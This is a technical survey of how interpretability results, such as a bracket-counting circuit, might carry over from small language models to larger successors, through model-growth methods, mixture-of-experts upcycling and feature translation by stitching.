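# Carrying understood components from weaker AI models into stronger successors

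## What it means to carry an understood component forward

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the resulting computation and mostly cannot say what it is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out from the weights and the network's internal activity, and to describe it in a way that a person can follow and test.

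The field's clearest results concern parts of small models, but developers keep replacing their models with stronger ones, which raises the practical question of what happens to those results. A component that someone has understood in one model (the source model) might carry over to a stronger one (the successor), either because developers copy it there or because the successor has something that matches it. A component can be anything that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a more abstract unit like a feature or a circuit. Whether the explanation carries over with the component is a separate and harder question.

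### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers; from the last vector it computes a probability for every possible next token. Between layers the information travels in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, so after layer *l* the stream is

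h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

and at any depth it is just the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additive form as central, because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components.

Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token in the context so far. It scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of the values into the residual stream. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second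 matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model one neuron at a time. The usual hypothesis about why, superposition, is that models represent far more properties than they have dimensions, so they store them in overlapping directions. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for a recognisable property of the input. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate an activation vector h as Dz, where the columns of D form a large dictionary of directions and z has only a few nonzero entries. Researchers may have moved too far away from neurons, however, since Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse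 a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that together carry out one task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers use ablation: they remove a component, or replace its activation with an average, and see what changes. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit is left intact. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, define it for a single prediction as

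F = P(circuit) / P(full model)

where P is the probability of the correct next token, and P(circuit) is that probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero. Their small model, trained on children's stories, gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and 11 neurons suffice for F = 0.95. A high F does not show that the full model depends on those neurons, since others may be able to do the same work. So they also ran the test the other way round, zeroing the 11 neurons and keeping the rest, and the probability fell to about a fifth of its old value.

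### A circuit that counts brackets

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how the model is trained. In an ordinary, dense model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost every channel, or entry, of the residual stream. Weight-sparse training sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. It gradually keeps fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which leaves little room to spread one concept over many of them.

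The team trained such models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, a pruning algorithm looked for the smallest set of nodes (individual neurons or channels) that could still do the task to a fixed standard, with all other nodes frozen at their average activation. In sparse models, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

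One task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted for it has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

Detection starts with the embedding (starting vector) of an opening bracket, which puts a signal into a few residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 reads this signal into one value channel, so that channel is active at opening brackets. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are the same everywhere, so it averages over all the tokens so far with equal weight. In simplified form, if k of the n tokens so far are opening brackets and each contributes an amount v, the head writes kv/n to residual channel 1249, whose size encodes the depth of nesting.

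A head in layer 4 then turns this graded quantity into a yes or no. It uses the depth signal as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs the head's attention whenever no token scores higher. The signal is strong enough to overcome the sink only on nested lists, where the head writes to a channel that promotes the double closing bracket. On flat lists, the head writes almost nothing.

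Because n is in the denominator, the model should close a nested list incorrectly once n exceeds kv/t, where t is the threshold. This happens when the list is long enough relative to its number of brackets. Gao and colleagues tried long lists on the full, unpruned model, and it did fail, in step with the weakening of channel 1249. They also raised k by putting unmatched opening brackets into a code comment ahead of a flat list, and the model closed the flat list with two brackets. These results are better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the examples it came from, because the researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit before testing for them.

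### How much of a model this covers

The bracket counter is a favourable case. The team studied three tasks by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit. They also removed some parts of the bracket circuit that they judged redundant. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, most of which the explanation does not cover.

The pruning is also open to some doubt. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, with clear results on two of three tasks. Drori then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a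 sensible pronoun task at similar accuracy. So pruning can assemble a circuit from parts that the full model never used in that way. Drori set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and thinks that averages may have given more faithful circuits. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because its predicted failures also appeared in the unpruned model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to measure how much of a weight-sparse transformer can be explained one weight at a time. They sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers. They set each one to zero in turn, noted where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. Then they kept the weight only where the rule applies. A rule passes if this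 recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, if keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%, and if the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

They ran the test on OpenAI's sparse Python model, on a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained, and on Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The stricter version of the test requires a rule to hold reliably over ten fresh samples of text.

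| Model | Weights whose rule passes on one fresh text | Weights whose rule passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract puts the share for sparse models at 12 to 31%, which matches neither column, so the strict figures seem safer to use. Pass rates also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Changing that model moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the sparse models stayed ahead. The rules can only mention nearby tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role counts as a failure, and the true share may be higher. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in a model designed to be readable, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable explanation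 of this limited kind.

### Weights, function and meaning

Someone who proposes to carry a component such as the bracket counter into a successor may be making any of three claims. The first is that the successor has the same weights, which anyone can check by comparing them. The second is that the component has the same function, meaning that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs and that those outputs affect the model's behaviour as before. Checking this takes interventions such as ablation. The third is that the component has the same meaning, that is, the human description of it still correctly predicts when it is active and how the rest of the model uses it. It is easy to assume that one claim implies the next, and the bracket counter shows how that can go wrong.

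Attention layer 3 sits between the head that counts and the head that applies the threshold, and it also writes to channel 1249. Its contribution closely tracks what layer 2 wrote, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it amplifies the signal. When they removed it to simplify the circuit, they had to rescale layer 2's contribution to compensate. A successor could have exact copies of the two heads but, after further training, use layer 3 for something else. The depth signal could then reach layer 4 too weak to outweigh the sink, and the component would fail, ending nested lists with a single bracket, even though every copied weight was intact.

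Drori observed a real case of this kind, although pruning, rather than further training, caused it. In the full model, one node in layer 0 had positive activations on male names. After pruning removed the parts around it and left its own weights unchanged, the same node had negative activations on female names.

A component's meaning can also change while its function stays the same. Suppose the successor trains on a wider range of text, including articles full of bracketed citations. On Python lists, every intervention gives the same result as before. Channel 1249 holds kv/n, and suppressing it removes the double bracket. But the channel is now also active in paragraphs with many citations, where nothing is nested, and later layers might come to use it there as a sign of scholarly prose. Someone who monitors the channel under the label "nesting depth" will misread it, even though the component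 still computes the same thing. The source model already had this problem, as the comment with stray brackets showed. The label "share of tokens so far that are opening brackets" would have carried over better, so how far a meaning carries depends partly on how carefully someone described the component.

A successor can also perform a component's function without inheriting its weights. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they also average over the context, but a shared mistake is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism.

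*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) relates the general problem to transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim formalised in causal inference. A causal effect is transportable if one can justify applying it in a new setting, given how that setting differs from the old one. By this standard, identical weights are only part of the justification, which must also account for the differences between the two models. According to the paper, interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the tools for doing this.

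### The cost of starting again, and four ways to respond

Each circuit took a researcher-day of work, for simple tasks in very small models built to be readable. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues have been unable to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The work is even slower in large ordinary models. Barez and colleagues note that the computation behind a behaviour may be spread across many components, and that most current methods for finding circuits explain only the choice of a single token.

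Most interpretability work serves only one model. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers usually use labelled data to build their tools, such as a direction that controls refusals or a probe for truthfulness, inside the one model they want to explain. When a successor arrives, they start again. This matters most where testing behaviour is not enough. Barez and colleagues give the examples of finding intentions that a model's outputs hide and verifying that a model lacks some capability. For such purposes, an explanation that is no longer true may be worse than none, because people will go on relying on it.

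There are four broad approaches. The first is to build the successor from the source model's trained weights, using methods known as model growth, and expect the understood parts to keep working inside it. The second is to train the successor in the usual way and fit a map between its activations and those of the source model, so that features and probes can be transferred between them. The third is to freeze the understood parts, so that further training changes only what surrounds them. The fourth is to carry nothing over, interpret each new model from scratch, and focus on making interpretation efficient enough to repeat.

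The choice depends on five questions, and there is experimental evidence on most of them. The first is whether copied layers keep their function after further training, since inheriting weights helps only if they do. The second is whether features keep their meaning as the model around them learns, which they may not do even if the layers keep their function. The third is whether larger models use the same circuits as smaller ones, because translation needs a counterpart in the other model. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this universality, in which models share algorithms, from a strong form, in which they also share internal representations, and they find less support for the strong form. The fourth is whether a stronger model predicts the world in a new way, with concepts the weaker model never had. If it does, even a perfect copy of the old parts would leave the most important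 computation unexplained. The fifth is whether models that reuse old parts can perform as well as models trained from scratch. If they can't, developers will have little reason to build them, however well anyone understands the parts.

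## Growing a larger model from a smaller one's weights

The most direct way to keep an explanation is to keep the model it explains, which is the idea behind model growth. In the strictest version, function-preserving growth, the larger network starts its further training with exactly the smaller one's outputs:

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x

Here f is the source model with weights θ, and g is the successor with its larger set of weights θ′.

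This is a very good place to start for a researcher who has already explained the source. The equality follows from algebra, so it holds even for rare and adversarial inputs that no test set would include. Before further training, the successor closes nested Python lists as the source did and makes the same mistakes on long lists for the same reasons. The old components are also easy to find. If channel 1249 carries the bracket signal in the source, the researcher knows where to look for it in the successor, whereas channel numbers would not be expected to match between two separately trained models. Because the starting point is known, the researcher can also track later changes by saving the successor at intervals, rerunning the old ablations on each saved copy, and narrowing down when a component stopped behaving as described. Explaining one such change should be much less work than explaining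 a new model.

The inheritance is indiscriminate, of course. The successor also receives every part of the source that nobody understood.

### How the methods developed

Most developers of these methods wanted to save computation. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) introduced function-preserving growth for image classifiers in *Net2Net*. They pointed out that the larger network immediately performs as well as the old one, and that researchers can safely train all its weights from the start because no random new parts send harmful gradients into the old ones. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, recounts that network morphism, published by another team in 2016, generalised the idea to a broader family of structural changes.

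*bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) extended Net2Net's widening to the transformer language models BERT and GPT, but the larger model's outputs differed slightly from the smaller one's. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023), short for "lossless model expansion", removed this error for a wide range of transformers and sizes. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a dense model of 1.78 billion parameters, in stages, into one of about 120 billion. According to Shravan, many laboratories grow models but few document it.

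### Widening a layer

Suppose a layer's neurons compute h_j = φ(w_j · x), where w_j holds neuron j's incoming weights and φ is a nonlinear function. The next layer receives the sum of v_j h_j over all neurons, where v_j is neuron j's outgoing weight. To widen the layer from n neurons to q, Net2Net keeps the original n and fills each new position with a copy of a randomly chosen one. If g(j) is the neuron that position j copies, and c is the number of copies of that neuron in the wider layer, counting the original, then the new weights are

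w′_j = w_g(j)  and  v′_j = v_g(j) / c

All c copies have the same activation h, so together they contribute c × (v/c) × h = vh, as the single neuron did.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weight v = 3, and its activation function is the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. On the input (2, 1), its activation is 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, so it contributes 3 × 3 = 9. Two clones with outgoing weights of 1.5 each contribute the same total, 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. Wang, Su and colleagues noticed that the split can be unequal, with outgoing weights αv and βv for any α and β that add up to 1. For example, weights of 1 and 2 give 3 + 6 = 9.

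Attention heads can be duplicated the same way. The copies keep the original head's query, key and value matrices and split its output matrix. If the head that counts brackets were duplicated, each copy would write half of the original signal to channel 1249.

The old explanation then applies to the two heads together, no longer to either alone. Ablating one of them halves the signal, whereas ablating the original head in the source model removed it. This is a small problem as long as someone records what was copied from where. But even when the larger model computes exactly the same function as the smaller one, a test on one component can give a different result.

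### Why equal clones stay equal

Let L be the loss, which training tries to reduce, and let δ be the rate at which L rises as the layer's summed output rises. By the chain rule, the gradients for neuron j are

∂L/∂v_j = δ h_j

∂L/∂w_j = δ v_j φ′(w_j · x) x

If two clones have the same w and the same v, everything on the right-hand side is the same for both, so they receive the same update and remain equal. This repeats at every later step, so together the two neurons can only ever compute what one could.

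Outgoing weights of 1 and 2 give the incoming weights gradients that differ by a factor of two. The table below shows one step of plain gradient descent on the same example, with δ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each version contributes 9 before the step.

| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Activation | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | (1.4, −1.3) | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.05 |
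| Equal clones, each | (1.7, −1.15) | 1.2 | 2.25 | 5.40 |
| Unequal clones, first | (1.8, −1.1) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5.15 (both clones) |
| Unequal clones, second | (1.6, −1.2) | 1.7 | 2.0 | |

The unequal clones already respond differently to the same input. The table also shows that all three versions computed the same function before the training step but three different functions after it, although the data and learning rate were identical. Even when its clones are equal, a grown model changes differently with more training than its source would have.

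In practice, the clones can separate more slowly, because most language models train with some form of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If one clone's gradients are consistently twice the other's, this division cancels most of the difference. Clones with unequal outgoing weights therefore move almost together at first, and drift apart as the ratio between those weights changes.

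Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens added a little noise to every copy after the first so that the copies would diverge. They considered this unnecessary when training already treats the copies differently at random, as dropout does by switching off random neurons at each step. With added noise, the larger model matches its source only approximately. The unequal split in *LEMON* keeps the match exact and still lets the copies diverge.

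A third option avoids clones by placing the old model in one half of the new width and leaving the other half dormant. Unlu compared this with cloning everything when doubling the width of a small story-writing model from 256 to 512. Both methods preserve the old function at the start. The clones did better over the next 16 training steps, and also over 128 steps with shuffled data and dropout. The dormant-half method did better over 128 steps with a fixed data order and no dropout. These were tiny models with one or two random seeds, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the results do show that developers can't use a perfect match at the start to predict which version will train best. The dormant-half method has an advantage for interpretability because it keeps each old component as a single component.

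### Widening through layer normalisation

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which complicates widening. At each token position, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. If widening duplicates only some entries, the mean and standard deviation change, making every output entry slightly wrong.

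Chen, Yin and colleagues measured how much growing a model harms its performance. They widened two 12-layer BERT models, from widths of 384 and 512 to 768, and recorded the loss on predicting masked words before any further training.

| Model | Loss, from width 384 | Loss, from width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| Widened by duplicating and rescaling | 1.89 | 1.70 |
| Source weights copied in, the rest random | 9.05 | 6.45 |
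| All weights random | 10.40 | 10.42 |

Growing the width from 384 to 768 duplicates every entry, which leaves the mean, standard deviation and loss unchanged. Going from 512 to 768 duplicates only some of the entries and raises the loss by 0.03. The third row is the most instructive for carrying components forward. Its models contain all of the source's weights, unaltered, but the one grown from width 384 predicts words little better than a random network. This is because the new random weights add noise to the old components' inputs.

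*LEMON* solves the normalisation problem by filling the extra entries with the average of the old ones. For example, the vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to (−1, 1). Padded with its average, it becomes (1, 3, 2). The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation falls to √(2/3), or about 0.82, so the vector normalises to about (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Multiplying the gains by 0.82 changes this to (−1, 1, 0). In general, the correction is √(D/D′) when the width grows from D to D′, where D′ is at most 2D. The old normalised entries are then unchanged, and the new ones are zero, so they initially add nothing.

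Exactness was not the main goal for most of these teams. Chen, Yin and colleagues also tried filling the new part of each matrix with weights from the next layer up. The larger model then no longer matched the smaller one, but it learned faster than the near-exact version, so they preferred it. A developer who cares only about training cost may well make the same choice.

### Adding layers

Net2Net deepens a network by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This leaves the network's output unchanged only if applying the activation function twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is true of the rectifier but not of the logistic sigmoid.

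Transformers make it easier, because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, inserts new blocks of the form

x → x + αB(x)

where B is the block's computation and α is a single learned number, the gate, which starts at zero. The proof that the output is unchanged is short. At α = 0, a new block returns its input x, whatever weights B contains. The first original block therefore receives the same vector as in the source and returns the same vector. If the first k original blocks all return what they did in the source, then so does block k + 1, because any new blocks in between pass the vector along untouched. By induction, the final vector is the same, and so is the prediction.

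The same result holds without a gate if the block's output matrix is zero. Multiplying by that matrix is the block's last operation, so B(x) = 0 and the proof works as before. In another variant, from Wang, Su and colleagues, the new block contains duplicated neurons with opposite outgoing weights, such as 1.5 and −1.5, so their contributions cancel.

Lok tested the gate and the zero output matrix on a real model, growing it from 12 layers to 48 and from 253 million parameters to 857 million. On a held-out batch of text, the largest difference between the source model's output scores and the grown model's was 0.00 for both methods.

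A silent block can still learn because the gradient for its gate, δ · B(x), is usually not zero, where δ is now the vector of the loss's sensitivities to each entry of the stream. The gradients for the weights inside B all contain the factor α, so they are zero at first. Training therefore changes the gate first, and then the weights inside the block. If the output matrix starts at zero instead, training changes that matrix first and then the rest of the block. If both the gate and the output matrix start at zero, the block never learns, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor.

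This operator disturbs existing explanations the least of all the growth operators. It does not duplicate or reorder the old components, and the new blocks initially do nothing that needs explaining. Researchers can later measure αB(x) directly to see how much each new block contributes.

### Stacking, depth up-scaling and learned maps

Several popular methods do without this protection. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, compare two ways of doubling the depth of a model with layers l1 to ln:

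Stacking: l1, l2, …, ln, l1, l2, …, ln

In-place copying: l1, l1, l2, l2, …, ln, ln

The copies are active from the start in both cases, so the model's outputs change immediately. Suppose, for example, that someone duplicates only the layer with the bracket counter's counting head. The second copy reads nearly the same signal as the first and writes it to channel 1249 again, so the channel holds about 2kv/n instead of kv/n. The later head's threshold t has not changed, so the model will now write two closing brackets whenever kv/n is above t/2. That will include some flat lists, where the model makes a new mistake even though both copies of the counting head work as described.

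In stacking, the copy of the first layer also receives the output of the last layer, which is unlike any input it had in training. Wang, Ding and colleagues found that this mismatch is visible in the weights. In their 20-layer source model, the average size of the weights rose gradually from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last. Stacking put a sudden drop back to 0.0323 in the middle of the grown model, about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. In-place copying kept the rise smooth and led to lower loss and better test scores, but only when the source had trained for at least roughly the compute-optimal amount for its size. Before that point, the layers are still similar enough that their order matters little.

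Depth up-scaling is another method of this kind. Shravan cites SOLAR, which extended a model from 7 billion to 10.7 billion parameters by duplicating and restacking its layers. Lok notes that such methods don't preserve the original model's function, so developers rely on further pretraining to recover the lost performance. The larger model still contains all the understood components, but a researcher would have to retest each one before relying on the existing explanation of it.

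LiGO, a method from 2023, learns how to grow. It treats the large model's weights as a linear function of the small model's,

θ_large = M θ_small

and uses a limited amount of training to find a good M. A full matrix of this kind would be impossibly large, so LiGO builds M from separate operators for width and depth. In simplified form, a weight matrix in layer i of the large model is

W′_i = Σ_k c_ik B W_k Aᵀ

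where W_k is the corresponding matrix in layer k of the small model, A and B are learned matrices that stretch it to the new width, and the numbers c_ik set how much each old layer contributes. Duplicating neurons and stacking layers are special cases, in which someone fixes A, B and c by hand.

Learned maps are the hardest case for inheritance. A new layer might be 0.7 of old layer 3 plus 0.3 of old layer 4. Because the layers are nonlinear, blending two heads' weights does not in general produce a blend of what the heads computed. Wang, Su and colleagues class LiGO as not lossless, so the successor's outputs don't match the source's either. Although the successor uses all of the source's weights, it may have no component to which an old explanation applies.

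### Why the position of normalisation matters

How much a stacked copy disturbs a model depends on where normalisation takes place. If F is a block's computation and LN is layer normalisation, the two common arrangements are

Pre-norm: h → h + F(LN(h))

Post-norm: h → LN(h + F(h))

The original transformer and BERT used post-norm. Most current language models use pre-norm, which is easier to train.

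Suppose that every block writes a vector of size 1 and that these vectors point in unrelated directions. In a pre-norm model, nothing shrinks the stream, so its size after N blocks is about √N. One more block changes it by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is a sixth when N is 36. *ResiDual* (2023) derives the same rate for the effect of an extra layer on the model's output. In a post-norm model, normalisation returns the stream to a fixed size after every block, so a new block's output can be as large as the stream it is added to. *SiameseNorm* (2026) also describes pre-norm as diluting the contribution of deep blocks and post-norm as giving each block a stronger influence.

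This helps in-place copying in a second way. In a pre-norm model, a block changes the stream only a little, so its copy receives nearly the same input and writes nearly the same output. If every block is copied, everything the blocks write roughly doubles, and the next normalisation divides most of that factor out, so duplicating every layer can do less harm than duplicating only the layer with the counting head. In a post-norm model, the first copy changes the stream substantially before the second receives it.

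Wang, Ding and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their pre-norm models lost little accuracy immediately after growth, even when the outputs no longer matched. They argue from the formulas that post-norm models would lose more. The simple zero gate also fails in post-norm models, because a block whose gate is zero still applies layer normalisation and returns LN(h), while the proof requires it to return h.

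But an arrangement that protects the old function may also limit what the new layers can add. In *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer models to imitate a larger one, either all at once or by adding three randomly initialised layers at a time. When all nine layers trained together, pre-norm and post-norm had nearly equal losses of 2.7603 and 2.7607. When the models grew in stages, post-norm was clearly better, with a loss of 2.7330 against 2.7658 for pre-norm. In the grown pre-norm model, the last three layers passed their input through almost unchanged on the batch of text the team examined. The main runs used a single random seed, and new random layers are a different case from copied ones. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above, since a new block that can barely change the stream can do little to improve it.

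### Turning one layer into many experts

Upcycling enlarges a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, by turning it into a mixture of experts. It replaces some feed-forward layers with sets of parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small network called the router, which chooses the experts that process each token. The model's depth and the width of its residual stream stay the same.

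In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) copied every weight of a trained dense model and replaced half of its feed-forward layers with 32 experts each. Every expert started as an exact copy of the layer it replaced. The router had no counterpart in the dense model, so it started with random weights. This expanded a language model from 248 million parameters to 2 billion.

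A random router sounds dangerous, but while the experts are identical it makes no difference which ones it picks. If it chooses a set S of experts and gives expert i the weight p_i, the layer's output is

y = Σ p_i E_i(x), summed over i in S

When every E_i is the same function E, y equals E(x) times the sum of the weights. If the weights add up to one, y = E(x), as in the dense model.

The argument depends on two conditions that real routers don't always meet. First, the weights of the chosen experts have to add up to one. In an example from Komatsuzaki and colleagues, a token's weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6, so the layer's output would be only 60% of its old size. Dividing each weight by 0.6 fixes this. Second, at least one expert has to process the token. The team mostly used a scheme in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed number, so some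 tokens may get no expert and therefore no feed-forward output. Letting each expert take more tokens makes this rarer.

The team normalised the weights in its image models but not in its language models, where normalisation slightly lowered the final scores on a set of language-understanding tasks, from 79.3 to 78.8. For the language models, it instead accepted a drop in quality at the start. In tests on image models, the initial drop was also larger when there were more experts and when the upcycled layers were near the bottom of the network.

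The experts then diverge without added noise, because the router sends them different tokens and they receive different gradients. An explained neuron in the dense layer becomes 32 neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights, each of which then trains on a different selection of tokens. The explanation needs amending even before the copies diverge, because each copy is active only when the router chooses its expert.

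Developers can also enlarge an existing mixture of experts. Wang, Ding and colleagues copied each expert along with its router weights and doubled the number of experts that process each token. The router then selects each expert together with its copy, and the pair produces the same output as the original as long as the weights on the experts' outputs still add up to the same total. Because the router treats the two alike, they have the same problem as equal clones. The team added noise of about 1% of the weights' original spread, which barely changed the loss but raised accuracy on later tests by about one percentage point. Larger amounts seemed to do harm.

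### From the first training step onwards

The exact methods guarantee that the source and successor compute the same function at the moment of growth. The guarantee no longer holds after the next weight update, as was the case for the three versions of the neuron.

Wang, Su and colleagues found that a successor can quickly move away from the function it inherits. They grew an image classifier from 6 layers to 12 and from width 512 to 768 with no loss of accuracy, then resumed training at three different learning rates. Accuracy fell almost immediately in all three runs, and it fell furthest at the highest rate. But the highest rate also led to the best final accuracy, so using a lower rate to try to preserve the old components would have produced a less accurate successor.

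A successor can also inherit more than weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and Unlu includes these averages and the learning-rate schedule in what a developer has to copy or reset. Two successors with the same weights and outputs can therefore take different first training steps. Shravan warns that some mistakes in growing a model leave a plausible loss but break a property that later training depends on. Comparing the outputs of source and successor directly, as Lok did, is a stricter test than checking that the loss looks right.

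None of these checks provides much evidence about the model a developer eventually ships. Lok's grown model at first matched its source to the last recorded digit, but after further training on other kinds of text, it lost most of its ability to predict the text its source had learned from.

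## Translating features between separately trained models

If further training soon changes an inherited component, it may be simpler not to inherit it. Researchers can instead run the same text through the source model and a separately trained successor, and fit a map that converts directions in one model's activations into directions in the other's. The two models can differ in width, depth and architecture. Fitting the map takes little computation, about 1% of what training a sparse autoencoder takes in one experiment described below.

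### Why separately trained models might match

Two language models trained on similar text should learn to represent many of the same properties, because whatever helps one predict the next word, such as the topic or the number of open brackets, should help the other too. If models also represent properties as directions in their activations, the two models might differ mainly in which direction represents which property. A linear map could then translate features from one model to the other without transferring any weights.

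*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes for how separately trained networks might compare. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and stronger networks learn better versions of them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) extends the second view and predicts that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality even when their architectures and kinds of data differ. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes.

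### Stitching two networks together

The usual test of the claim is stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Bansal and colleagues developed the method further. They cut two trained networks at the same depth and joined the lower layers of network B to the upper layers of network A with a small new layer, s. They froze everything except s and trained it on the task. The stitching penalty is

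min over s of L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A)

where L is the error on test images. A penalty near zero means that B's lower layers can stand in for A's.

Two networks need a layer to join them because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Even networks that differed only in this order would fail if connected directly. But the joining layer has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues used a linear map, and as a control they stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The stitched network performed much worse than the trained one, especially when the join was at a deeper layer.

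The stitching penalty was low between trained image classifiers. It was at most 3% at any layer for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and up to 5% when the team fitted a network trained without labels into one trained with labels. When the team stitched networks of unequal ability, the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000, and those of a wider network improved a narrower one, though not the other way round. This fits the idea that stronger models learn better versions of the same representations, which translation requires.

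### When a stitch succeeds for the wrong reason

Even so, a low penalty may be weak evidence about what either network represents. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy when a stitch fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspected that stitches produce activations that differ from those the receiving layers normally get but lead to similar answers.

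Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases where the two networks were known to use different information. One network classified plain patches of colour, and the other recognised greyscale digits. The team joined the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network, then trained and tested the stitch on the coloured patches. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The patches contained no shapes, so the stitch cannot have passed on information about shape.

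The team then replaced the sending network with made-up activations. They chose a random vector for each class, made noisy copies of it, and stitched these into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This mostly failed at the first two of six stitching points. At the other four, accuracy was between 96.6% and 100%, though the classifier scores only 76.1% on real photographs.

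Linear algebra explains this. If the activations for each class c cluster around a point m_c, and these points are linearly independent, then for any choice of targets t_c there is a linear map s with s(m_c) = t_c for every class. A stitch trained on labels can therefore send each cluster to a point that the receiving layers already classify as c, whatever the cluster originally represented. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread the clusters out. They reject a shared model of reality as the explanation for their results, but acknowledge that Huh and colleagues base their hypothesis mainly on comparing the geometry of activations, with stitching as supporting evidence.

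*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching by how closely the geometries of two representations agree. The bound shows that similar models can be stitched, but it does not show that successful stitching implies similarity.

Suppose a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, detects true statements in the source model. The successor might separate the same test statements by how often they appear online. A map fitted to those statements could match truth in the source model to frequency in the successor, and the probe would then pass its tests while measuring frequency.

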